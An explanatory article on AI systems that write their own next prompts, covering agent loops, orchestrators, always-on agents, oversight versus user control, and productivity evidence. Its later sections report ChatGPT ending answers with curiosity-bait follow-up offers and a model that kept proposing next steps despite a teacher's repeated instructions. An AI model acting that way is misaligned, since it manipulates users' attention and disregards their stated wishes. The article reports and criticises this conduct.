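# Oversight and user control in AI systems that write their own follow-up prompts

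## How an AI system comes to write its own next prompt

A prompt is text that a language model treats as a request. When chatbots became widely used in late 2022, people wrote the prompts and the models answered them. AI systems now write many prompts themselves. They suggest the user's next question, continue from their own last answer, instruct other AI systems, and start work that nobody requested. A self-generated prompt is any prompt written by an AI system, whether a person sends it or the system acts on it directly.

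Whoever writes a prompt decides what the task is and often when it begins. As an AI system writes more of its own prompts, the person who set it up has to work out which decisions are still theirs.

### The single exchange

In the simplest use of a chatbot, a person writes a prompt, the model answers, and nothing happens until the person writes again. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* describes how users type, wait, and then move the answer somewhere else themselves.

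A chat pauses after each reply because a language model takes in text, produces a continuation, and then stops until it is run again. The model keeps no record of the previous run, so the chat software stores every message and feeds the whole conversation back to the model each time the user presses Enter.

The model receives text as a single stream, divided by role labels that mark whether each piece came from the user, the model itself or a tool such as a web search. Most products add another label for the standing instructions of the company that runs the service. Developers train their models on many conversations laid out this way, so the model learns to treat words under the user's label as a request and words under its own label as something it has already produced.

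The chat software adds the labels that show who wrote each message, so a label doesn't prove authorship. Any program with access to the model can take a sentence the model just wrote, label it as the user's and run the model again. The model then receives the sentence in exactly the same form as if a person had typed it. Self-generated prompts therefore don't require a new kind of model, only software that puts model-written text where a user's request would go or runs the model again without waiting for a user.

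### Four forms of self-generated prompt

A suggested follow-up is a self-generated prompt that the software shows to the user and that takes effect only if the user accepts it. For example, a chatbot might display a button that reads "Make me a checklist for the March filing" under an answer about tax deadlines. If the user clicks the button, the software adds those words to the conversation as a message from the user, even though the user did not write them.

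An agent is a language model that uses tools repeatedly to pursue a goal, choosing its own steps. According to *Agents on the Desktop*, a newsletter letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the main way to build one is to give the model a set of function calls that let it do things such as read and edit files or send messages. The model writes out a call in a fixed format. The software runs the function, adds the result to the stream under a tool label and runs the model again. This cycle of acting, reading the result and deciding what to do next is called the agent loop. The model's last output and the tool's result serve as the next prompt, without a new request from the user. The cycle continues until the model produces an answer without a tool call or the software reaches a limit on steps or cost.

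Some agents, called orchestrators, delegate work to other agents, called subagents. A subagent may be another copy of the same model. The orchestrator writes a few sentences or paragraphs of instructions, and the software typically opens a new conversation with that text in place of the user's request. The subagent sees only the parts of the user's original text that the orchestrator chose to copy into its instructions.

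Self-started work begins on a schedule, an event or the system's own judgement, without a new request from the user. A schedule is the most conservative trigger, since the user may have written the instruction weeks earlier and only its sending is automatic. Events give the system more to interpret. *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you*, a news article on the company's ChatGPT Work, reports that its Scheduled Tasks can run at set times or whenever a monitored event occurs. *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (Digital Trends, 2026) gives OpenAI's example of an agent that investigates a software bug as soon as somebody mentions it in Slack, a workplace chat service. The widest trigger is the system's own search for useful work. The system reads the user's mail, calendar or files, finds something that looks like a task, and writes itself the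 instruction.

| Form | Who writes the prompt | Who sends it | When a person sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested follow-up | The model | The user, by accepting it | Before it takes effect |
| Agent loop | The model, with tool results added | The software, automatically | During the run if the user is watching, otherwise afterwards |
| Orchestrator's instruction to a subagent | The orchestrator | The software that starts the subagent | Usually afterwards, and only if someone opens the record |
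| Self-started work | The user in advance, or the system itself | A clock, an event or the system | Often only when a result or notification arrives |

A single product can combine these mechanisms. An assistant may find a task on its own, work through it in an agent loop, pass part of it to subagents and end by suggesting a follow-up. A persona, a named role or character that shapes how a model speaks and decides, can be added to any of them.

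### From BabyAGI to the always-on agents of 2026

The idea of letting a model write its own tasks became popular in the spring of 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capital investor who programs as a sideline, published a short script under the name BabyAGI. The user supplied an objective and a first task. The sample settings gave "Solve world hunger" as the objective and "Develop a task list" as the task. From there the script ran as follows:

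1. It took the first task off the list and sent it to the model, along with the objective and any stored results that looked relevant. The model wrote an answer, and the script saved it.
2. It sent that answer back to the model with the objective and the remaining tasks, and asked for new tasks that did not overlap with the old ones.
3. It sent the model the whole list and asked for it in a better order.
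4. It went back to the top of the list and repeated the cycle.

The person had no part in any of these steps. After the first task, the model wrote every task it received. The early script also had no test for whether it had achieved the objective, so it kept running, and adding charges for use of the model, until somebody stopped it. Its first version had essentially no tools, so it "did" a task by writing text about it.

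Auto-GPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released at about the same time, had tools for searching the web, writing files and running code. The user gave the agent a name, a role and a few goals. On each turn, the program had the model write out its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of that plan and one command to carry out. By default, the program then waited for the user to authorise the command, but in "continuous mode" it ran commands without waiting.

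Both projects drew enormous attention, but neither was dependable. One reason is that errors accumulate over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and nothing catches its mistakes, it completes twenty steps without an error only about 36 percent of the time. The loop makes this worse because a fact the model invents in one step enters the next as established material. Memory was also limited. The standard GPT-4 of that spring could take in roughly 6,000 words at once, so agents lost access to earlier work and would repeat searches or keep returning to the same plan. The model was also the only check on its own results, and asking it to criticize them produced more text from the same source without adding an outside check.

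Later products used more robust software to run the same loop, but for some time users still started each task. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could operate a web browser, in July 2025. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, an interview with the team that built it, Isa Fulford of OpenAI says that the user initiates every agent task "right now", and that in future the agent should also act without being asked. Within months, OpenAI took a step in that direction with ChatGPT Pulse, a feature that drew on the user's email and calendar. Writing for OpenAI in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo presented it as help with things that matter to people even when they don't think to ask or don't know how.

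Anthropic moved toward self-prompting through scheduling. Its *Release notes* (2026) record recurring browser tasks for the model Claude in November 2025, and scheduled tasks in Cowork, its agent for office work, in February 2026. By July 2026 those tasks could run with none of the user's devices online. This change matters because users could no longer rely on closing their laptop to stop the agent.

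In the autumn of 2026 the large companies began to sell agents that never switch off:

- Muse, from Meta, came out on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas".
- Dots followed on 29 September. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each runs on its own computer in the cloud, and when it has no assigned task it does background research, which OpenAI limits to reading.
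- Gemini Spark is Google's entry, under the description "your 24/7 personal AI agent", as quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*.
- Claude Duet opened as a research preview on 21 October. Anthropic describes it as an app in which Claude "works as a proactive agent". It sends the user a brief each morning and keeps watch on connected apps during the day.

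These descriptions come from the products' makers and do not establish how well the agents work. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* notes that Dots stumbled a few times in the live demonstrations at their launch. There is better evidence of demand, as the same article cites an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower of about 2.8 million downloads of Muse in its first two weeks. These products clearly have access to more than BabyAGI did. BabyAGI could fill a screen with tasks, while a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, including those where people keep their correspondence and their accounts.

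### One unpaid invoice, several ways

Suppose that a freelance designer has billed a client 1,200 dollars, and the payment is now three weeks late.

In a single exchange, a user notices that a payment is missing from her accounts, opens a chatbot and asks for a polite reminder. She reads the draft, changes a line, pastes it into an email and sends it. The model chose some of the wording, but she did everything else, including deciding that three weeks was long enough to wait.

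The system may also suggest a follow-up, such as a button beneath the draft that reads "Add a 5 percent late fee". The user had not been thinking about a fee. She can easily decline, and if she accepts, she is the one who clicks. But the system raised this option and left out others, such as phoning or waiting another week.

In an agent loop, the system decides much of how to carry out a request. Suppose a user writes "Chase the unpaid invoice" to an agent that can read her email and her accounts. The agent finds two open invoices for the same client. It reads some old messages, concludes that the client disputes the smaller bill, settles on the larger one, looks up an address and writes the reminder. The user set the goal, but the agent made several choices that the finished email doesn't show: which invoice she meant, which record to rely on where the inbox and the accounts disagreed, and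 how long to look before writing.

With an orchestrator, the designer can make an even broader request, such as "Close my books for September." The orchestrator gives one subagent the bank statement to check and writes to another, "Draft a firm reminder for invoice 114, now 22 days late." But in August the designer told the client that the end of October would be fine. The orchestrator has read that message but does not pass it on, so the subagent follows its instruction correctly and produces a reminder that will embarrass her. She no longer decides what information each subagent receives, and she would have to open the record of the run to discover what the orchestrator left out.

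An AI system can start work without a request from the user. Claude Duet can identify unpaid invoices through the accounting and payment services QuickBooks and Stripe, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*. Tom's Guide describes a similar case for Dots, in which the agent notices an invoice that the user still has to send, prepares it and asks the user to approve it. In both cases the system decides that the matter is worth raising, and the user first learns of it when a draft is ready.

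Duet checks connected accounts every few hours because checking nonstop would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster, as Anthropic explains in Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*. Business Today adds that the agent can misjudge urgency and miss updates between checks. For example, it could draft a payment reminder at eleven and not notice that the client paid at noon. Background work also counts towards the plan's usage limits, and subscribers may reach them "sooner than with chat alone", in Anthropic's words as reported by ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). The agent's choices therefore partly determine how a subscriber's paid allowance is used.

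In all of these versions, the designer can still make the final decision about whether the reminder goes out. Duet, for example, requires approval before it sends a message. But at the start she also considered whether the client was really late and whether she wanted to press the point. By the end she decides only whether to send a finished email, and unless she goes back through the accounts herself, she relies on the system for the answers to the earlier questions.

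### User control and oversight

Calling the designer "in control" for as long as that button is there conflates two things that don't always occur together.

User control is the user's ability to decide what the system does, change it and stop it. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes how a user can pause a task that seems stuck, ask for a summary of its progress, or stop it entirely and receive partial results. Oversight means that the user, or anyone else responsible, checks what the system does and has the power to correct it. A user can have control without ever using it, but oversight requires someone to do the checking.

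So a user can control a system that nobody checks. The designer has complete control of her agent, since she can revoke its access to her email at any time, but there is no oversight if she never looks at what it reads, drafts or concludes from her accounts. Consumer products make this more likely because nobody else is in a position to look. The Duet preview is open to individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans but not to organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans, so its users have no administrator or manager who would ordinarily check the agent's work if they don't.

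The reverse happens with agents that companies deploy for their customers. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced Presence, a product for companies that want agents to answer questions, resolve issues and take approved actions in company systems (OpenAI, 2026). A customer who writes to such an agent is its user and can make requests, but the company decides what the agent may do and can examine and adjust its conduct. The company's oversight may be quite thorough, but it gives the customer no control.

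Employees usually fall between these positions. According to Anthropic, administrators of Claude's Enterprise plans have been able since May 2026 to decide which connectors, and which tools on each connector, are available to each role in the organisation. An employee on such a plan directs the agent's daily work within limits that someone else set. Because those limits only restrict what the agent can reach, an employer that sets them carefully but never examines the agent's results is not yet overseeing the system.

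The agent that writes a prompt and the agent that reads it can belong to people on opposite sides of the same transaction. OpenAI is previewing specialist Dots that do defined jobs inside organisations under their own identity and credentials, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* lists invoice processing among the jobs in early internal testing. The designer's agent may soon write a reminder that a client's agent reads. She can stop her own agent but has no control over the client's, and she and the client each decide separately whether anyone checks their own agent.

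## Checking whether the productivity gain is real

People usually let an agent start more work because they believe that it already saves them time. Before delegating more, it helps to ask what exactly has increased, because "productivity" can refer to any of four measures:

- **Felt productivity** is whether people report that they work faster or more easily.
- **Speed on one task** is how long a defined piece of work takes with the system and without it.
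- **Volume of output** is how many emails, reports or code changes people produce in a given period.
- **Finished work** is the part of that output that reaches other people and that they use.

These measures can change independently. The freelance designer might feel faster because her reminders arrive already drafted, spend half as long on each one, and send twice as many, but still not get paid any sooner.

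Most of the detailed evidence comes from programming, where the tools keep a record of each stage. A programmer saves a set of changes as a commit, then asks colleagues, through a pull request, to review the changes and merge them into the shared code. A release packages the merged code for users. Other office work rarely leaves such a clear record, so the figures below may not apply to it.

### Felt productivity

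Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested an assistant that offered unrequested suggestions about code quality while professional developers did their normal work. Fifteen developers completed the five-day study. Ten said the suggestions helped them finish tasks more quickly, and nine said more easily. But only four rated the suggestions as reliable, and seven felt comfortable accepting them. JetBrains, the software company whose product contained the assistant, supported the study and supplied the participants from its own research panel, so these developers may have viewed the tool more favorably than most developers would.

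People's preferences can also differ from their results. For *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students write code for 20 minutes each with an ordinary chat assistant and one of three proactive versions. Two of the proactive versions left at least 20 seconds between suggestions, and between 80 and 90 percent of the students who used them preferred them to ordinary chat. The third waited only 5 seconds and showed more suggestions at once. Only 47 percent of its users preferred it to ordinary chat, and many of the others called it distracting or annoying. Yet its users improved their test results almost as much as students using one of the more popular versions.

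Feelings still affect the total gain because people can refuse help or turn it off. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a client presentation. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, and others read that the helper had approached them unasked. Unrequested help produced more "self-threat", the feeling that something has called one's competence or independence into question. For ChatGPT, the average self-threat score was 2.37 when people had asked for help and 2.70 when they hadn't, and their rated likelihood of using it in future was 66 and 57 respectively. A colleague's unrequested help was just as threatening as ChatGPT's.

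A second experiment, with 571 workers, compared an assistant that offers to help with one that drafts the presentation without asking. Self-threat averaged 2.47 when the worker had asked for help, 2.93 when the assistant offered it, and 2.84 when the assistant acted without asking. The last two scores did not differ significantly, so asking "Would you like me to proceed?" did not remove the added self-threat.

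These effects were small. In the second experiment, the type of help accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in self-threat. The participants also responded to a written scenario, and the intentions they reported may not match what they would do after a month with a real assistant. Kuo and colleagues recorded actual use, and 8 of their 18 participants kept the assistant on after the required five days. A team that measures time saved only among the people who kept a feature will overstate its value to everyone who received it.

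### Speed on one task

Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to respond to an unrequested suggestion and 101.4 seconds to respond to one they had asked for. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the two kinds of suggestion really took equally long (reported p = 0.0016).

The timing began when a suggestion appeared in the chat and ended when the developer accepted or copied it. This leads to several problems:

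- The suggestions came in different formats. Of the requested ones, 42 percent were example snippets that the developer had to adapt, compared with 15 percent of the unrequested ones. Most of the unrequested suggestions were patches that the developer could apply directly.
- The statistical test was designed for matched pairs, but the researchers had 50 requested sessions and 33 unrequested ones. They drew 33 at random from the larger group to even the numbers, which does not make the sessions natural pairs. The p-value therefore deserves less weight than it seems to.
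- The timing left out suggestions that developers rejected. By the rates that Kuo and colleagues report, developers opened a little under half of the 229 interventions. When the assistant stepped in just after a developer had declined an AI edit, developers dismissed it 62 percent of the time. Each dismissal takes a moment and may break the developer's concentration.

Even a perfect measurement of this kind would cover only how quickly developers handled a suggestion, and they might be quick because they read it less carefully.

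*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off in an experiment with 18 programmers. It compared an assistant that waited for prompts with two that took the initiative. A basic proactive version reduced the time people needed to understand the assistant's responses, but it disrupted their work. A version with a visible cursor for the AI and conversations attached to particular parts of the code caused less disruption. Some participants found they understood their own code less well and worried about maintaining it. Any extra maintenance work would come weeks later, so timing the original task would not measure it.

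The experiment by Chen and colleagues provides better evidence of speed because it measured how much correct work students completed in a fixed time. Compared with ordinary chat, the three proactive versions raised the share of passed test cases by 12.1, 18 and 11.6 percent, and all three increases were statistically significant. Students were also more likely to write their own tests on one type of task.

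But the ordinary chat assistant could not see the students' code, while the proactive versions could, and one student called the ordinary version "pretty useless" for that reason. The experiment therefore does not separate the benefit of speaking first from the benefit of seeing the code. A buyer who wants to know what unrequested suggestions add should ask for a comparison with a version of the same assistant that has the same access but responds only when asked.

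Results for AI coding tools in general vary widely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 percent faster, and a field study in which experienced open-source developers worked 19 percent more slowly. The kind of work probably explains part of the difference. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. Speed gains on new, self-contained tasks are therefore a poor guide to gains on old, complicated systems.

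### Volume of output

The same company provides some of the best evidence on volume. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. He and colleagues obtained records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

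That raw figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is an increase of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. Developers gained about 12 percent when they first adopted AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more.

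He et al. found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so engineers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests overall. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from about 14 to 42 percent depending on the statistical method, and the lowest were not significant at the usual threshold. The company also had unusually good conditions, with no limits on AI spending. Average spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

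Much of the extra work fell to reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Humans reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. Automated reviewers covered most of the rest. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But reversals are a crude measure that misses faults nobody has found yet.

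Other research also finds that AI-generated code burdens reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues, who analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that AI-generated code went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review.

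*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI code from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

The most prominent figure for agents that run with fewer interruptions comes from a vendor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). In auto mode, an automated check approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic does not give the comparison's sample size, period or method, and it did not assign users to the mode at random.

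The lack of random assignment matters because productive people often adopt new tools first. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers before they used AI. If Anthropic's customers behave similarly, some or all of the 25 percent could have existed before anyone switched on auto mode. The figure may reflect a real gain but doesn't establish one, so a company should not budget for it as an expected return.

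### Finished work that others use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, so they could trace the gain from the first lines of code to a release.

| Measure | Increase with AI tools |
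|---|---|
| Commits, with autocomplete only | 40 percent |
| Commits, adding agents that work alongside the developer | 140 percent |
| Commits, adding agents that work on their own | 180 percent |
| Projects worked on, with all tools | 50 percent |
| Releases | 30 percent |

The 30 percent figure for releases reflects only autocomplete and agents that work alongside a developer. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because those agents cannot release software directly. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the systems that most resemble an agent starting its own tasks.

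Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to later stages, where people still have to review changes and prepare releases. They model AI output and human effort as inputs that can only partly replace each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so a large supply of one input makes up for very little of the other.

A simplified version with invented weights shows how strong this limit can be. Let *X* be the amount of AI-written code, *H* the human effort at the next stage, and *Y* the output of that stage. If both inputs have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

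Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When code (*X*) and human effort (*H*) are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to about 1.21, and even unlimited code would raise it only to about 1.26. To get more, the team has to increase human effort at that stage or find a way to need less of it.

More releases also do not guarantee more use. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data do not show which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, which might save a department many hours without appearing in an app store.

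### The strongest case for the gains

A supporter of these tools can fairly reply that 30 percent more releases is a large improvement by most standards. Demirer and colleagues found no sign that adopters were pulling ahead of their matched counterparts before adopting the tools. They also checked their method by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The effect on commits grew with each generation of tools, so estimates from older products may understate what current ones can do.

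Short studies may also miss much of the benefit. In He and colleagues' data, the effect of adoption was about 1.5 times after three months and 2 times after nine. A two-week trial would have measured little more than the initial jump. If companies also move people to the stages that hold up the work, as Demirer recommends in Eastwood's article, more of the early gain should reach users.

This evidence makes a good case for AI assistance in programming under favourable conditions, but a much weaker one for letting a system choose its own tasks. The researchers did not separate work that a developer requested from work that an agent began unasked, and the experiments on unrequested suggestions lasted minutes or days. An agent that chooses its own task can do the wrong one well. A count of completed work would still go up, so the user also needs to know how often she wanted the work.

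### Calculating the net gain

Suppose the designer's agent starts 20 tasks in a month, such as drafting reminders and sorting receipts. The figures here are invented. She wanted 60 percent of the tasks, and each of those saves her 15 minutes. She spends 3 minutes reading each result, whether she wanted it or not. She misses one error and spends 60 minutes fixing it.

Net gain = (tasks × share wanted × minutes saved) − (tasks × minutes to read) − (errors × minutes to repair)

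The 12 wanted tasks save 180 minutes. Reading takes 60 minutes and the error takes another 60, so she gains 60 minutes over the month. A dashboard that counted only time saved would show three times that gain.

| Invented case | Time saved | Reading | Repairs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent wanted, one error | 180 min | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| 40 percent wanted, one error | 120 min | 60 min | 60 min | 0 min |
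| 60 percent wanted, 6 minutes to read each | 180 min | 120 min | 60 min | 0 min |
| 60 percent wanted, two errors | 180 min | 60 min | 120 min | 0 min |
| 60 percent wanted, 1 minute to read each, two errors | 180 min | 20 min | 120 min | 40 min |

The gain disappears if she wants only 40 percent of the tasks, if reading takes twice as long, or if she misses one more error. The last row shows why she can't just read faster. Skimming saves her 40 minutes, but she loses 60 to one more missed error.

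Adding tasks does not necessarily help either. An agent will probably find the obvious jobs first, such as the overdue invoice, and later suggestions may be less useful. At these figures, an extra task she doesn't want takes 3 minutes of her time even if it contains no mistake. She should therefore calculate the gain separately for each kind of task, since time saved on invoice reminders could hide time lost on receipts.

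### What a team should record

A team can replace the invented figures with its own by keeping a short log for each kind of self-started task:

- **Whether someone wanted it.** The user should decide from the task's title, before seeing a polished result. A task counts towards time saved only if somebody would otherwise have done it. Useful extra work may have value, but it belongs in a separate column.
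- **How long the work takes by hand.** The team should time a sample before switching the system on, because people's later guesses will be unreliable.
- **How long people spend on the result.** This includes reading, correcting and dismissing it, and getting back to whatever they were doing. Colleagues who review the work should log their time too.
- **Errors and repair time.** The team should keep each month's record open for several more weeks, since a wrong figure in an invoice may surface only when the client complains.
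- **What happened to the work.** For reminders this could be the number of days until payment, and for software whether anyone used the new feature.
- **Subscription and usage charges.** These should sit beside the value of the hours saved.

A team also needs something to compare the log with. It could switch self-started work on for some weeks and off for others, choosing the weeks at random and leaving the rest of the assistant unchanged. A larger organisation could introduce the feature to its departments in random order. In either case, the results should include people who turned the feature off.

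Twenty tasks are too few for a firm decision. If the designer wanted 12 of 20, the long-run share of wanted tasks could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 percent, and at 40 percent she gains nothing. If she wanted 60 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50 to 70 percent. Serious errors are rarer than unwanted tasks, so the harm they cause takes longer to estimate, and one serious error can outweigh months of small savings.

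Managers should also not make any single number in the log a target. If they reward employees for the number of agent tasks they accept, employees have a reason to accept tasks they didn't want, and the share of tasks recorded as wanted will rise without saving any time.

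## Using suggested follow-up prompts without being steered by them

A log doesn't show whether a user who accepted a suggested prompt was about to type the same words herself. The suggestion may have only saved her a few seconds, or it may have changed what she asked for by offering something she would never have thought of.

### How software produces a suggestion

Most products make suggestions by sending the conversation back to the language model after it answers and asking for the user's next message. The model can only predict this from the text, without access to what the user intends, so it does best when the conversation already implies the next step.

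Anthropic's *Keyboard shortcuts* describes how Claude Code suggests prompts. After each response, the software can send a short background request to the model running the session. The request counts towards the user's usage limits, but it costs little because it reuses the stored conversation. Before the user's first message, there is no conversation to draw on, so Claude Code shows an example command based on files she has worked on recently.

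Qwen Code's *Followup Suggestions* describes a similar coding agent in more detail. Qwen Code sends the conversation history to a model and asks what the user would naturally type next. After the agent fixes a bug, for example, the suggestion might be "run the tests". Qwen Code then filters out suggestions of more than 12 words or more than one sentence, praise such as "looks good", and phrases in the assistant's voice, such as "Let me...". These filters remove a lot of useless text, but they also select for suggestions that sound like the user.

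Agno, a toolkit for building agents, leaves more to the developer. According to Agno's *Agent with Followup Suggestions*, follow-up suggestions are off by default. When a developer turns them on, a second model call uses the user's input and the response to generate three suggestions, unless the developer sets another number. Both Agno and Qwen Code can use a different, possibly cheaper model for this step than the one that wrote the answer.

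### Which key accepts and which key runs

A user can send a suggested prompt in one step or two. With two steps, one key copies the text into the input box, where the user can edit it, and another key sends it. With one step, a single key copies and sends the text.

| Product | Fills in the text for editing | Accepts and sends at once | Dismisses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Tab or Right arrow, then Enter to send | Not among the documented keys | Typing |
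| Qwen Code | Tab or Right arrow | Enter | Typing |
| Agno | Depends on the developer's interface | Depends on the developer's interface | Depends on the developer's interface |

These keys can change between versions. *Claude Code Digest* (2026), an unofficial summary of changes to the product's documentation, recorded on 31 March that pressing Enter once accepted and ran a suggestion. Anthropic's current instructions describe filling in the text before running it. A user who learned the keys in one version, or in one of the two products, could send a suggestion by habit when she only meant to look at it.

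A separate step between accepting a suggested prompt and submitting it matters most when the assistant can act. Suppose a freelance designer's agent suggests "Send the reminder with a 5 percent late fee". If accepting only fills in the text, she can lower the fee or delete it before submitting. If accepting also submits the prompt, the agent starts acting on the original wording, and her next chance to object is a later approval request, if the product has one.

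Even a suggestion that only fills in text can overwrite what someone is writing. In *Remove the prompt suggestions feature on desktop*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a ChatGPT user describes pressing the arrow keys to move around a half-written prompt and having a suggestion replace it. By the user's own estimate, this happens with 40 percent of prompts. The fault is easy to avoid. A key that people already use for editing should not also replace their text.

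Qwen Code has an experimental setting, off by default, that starts executing a suggestion before the user submits it. This saves waiting time when the prediction is right, but work can also start on a request the user never makes. A team should find out what that work can read or change before turning the setting on.

### Predicting the next request or prolonging the conversation

Some suggested prompts predict what the user will type next. A coding assistant might suggest "run the tests" because developers often test code after changing it, and a company can check that prediction against what users actually type. Other suggestions are meant to keep the conversation going, and they count as successful whenever the user replies, even if she already had what she came for.

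In March 2026, users complained that ChatGPT had begun to end its answers with follow-up offers meant to arouse curiosity. TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* gives an example. The writer asked what a heart valve replacement was and got a complete answer. ChatGPT then offered to explain what the operation feels like, its risks, its survival rates, and which famous people have had one. A patient might well need the survival rates, but the famous patients are there to arouse curiosity, and the writer warned that a reader could lose half an hour to them.

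The complaints followed the release of a new ChatGPT model on 3 March. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) described the model as having fewer "unnecessary dead ends", though it isn't established that this aim produced the teasers. TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* reports that OpenAI updated the model in mid-March to reduce what the company called "teaser-style phrasing". The examples in OpenAI's release notes included "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". Phrases like these hold back the information the user needs to decide whether to continue, unlike a suggestion such as "run the tests", which she can judge without accepting it.

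*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a personal blog post, concludes that the teasers probably came from OpenAI's system prompt, the company's standing instructions to its models. The author asked OpenAI's models "How can I rake my yard?", a question that often triggered teasers, 450 times without a system prompt. None of the answers contained a teaser, nor did any of 864 answers to other questions from eight models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the ChatGPT website, the author could still get a teaser on 16 March but not on 17 March, and several models seemed to change at the same time. The conclusion is a reasonable inference from a small test, but OpenAI could have changed other things in ChatGPT on the same day.

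The same test also found many ordinary offers to do more work. They appeared in 71 percent of GPT-5.4 mini's answers, compared with 16 to 19 percent for GPT-5.3 and three Claude models and 6 to 7 percent for two Gemini models. The samples were small, with only 33 answers from one Claude model, but the results suggest that removing teasers still leaves many unrequested offers, and that how often they appear depends heavily on the model.

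OpenAI says it measures success by return visits rather than session length, as 9to5Mac reported when the company added break reminders to ChatGPT. This gives the company less reason to prolong a single conversation. But the measure doesn't distinguish useful suggestions from distracting ones, since a user may return because the last answer helped her or because it left something unresolved.

### Why one switch may not stop the offers

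People who try to turn these offers off often find that the obvious setting controls something else. In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, the writer switched off "Show follow up suggestions in chats", but the offers continued. Telling ChatGPT not to ask follow-up questions also failed, but a stricter instruction never to end a response with a question worked. Several users in the OpenAI forum thread *Disable or Customize the "Follow Up" Suggestions* also found that the setting did not remove the questions.

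The likely reason is that a product can contain two kinds of suggestion. Some are buttons or dimmed text that the interface adds after the answer, and a switch can hide these. Others are closing offers that the model writes as part of the answer, so the user has to get the model to leave them out.

The French edition of TechRadar's heart valve article, *ChatGPT vous bombarde de questions après chaque réponse*, reports that the mobile app has a "Follow-up suggestions" switch but the website does not. The writer added a custom instruction on the website telling ChatGPT to stop after the main information and not to propose related topics unless asked. The offers became less frequent but did not disappear.

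Complaints continued with later models. In *Serious Report*, a high school teacher says GPT-5.6 kept proposing next steps in lesson planning despite repeated custom instructions against it. ChatGPT also added a suggestion to a conversation about how to stop them. Another forum member recommended trying the same prompt in a temporary chat to see whether saved memories were responsible. The teacher's account doesn't show how common the problem is, but it is a reason to retest custom instructions after a model update.

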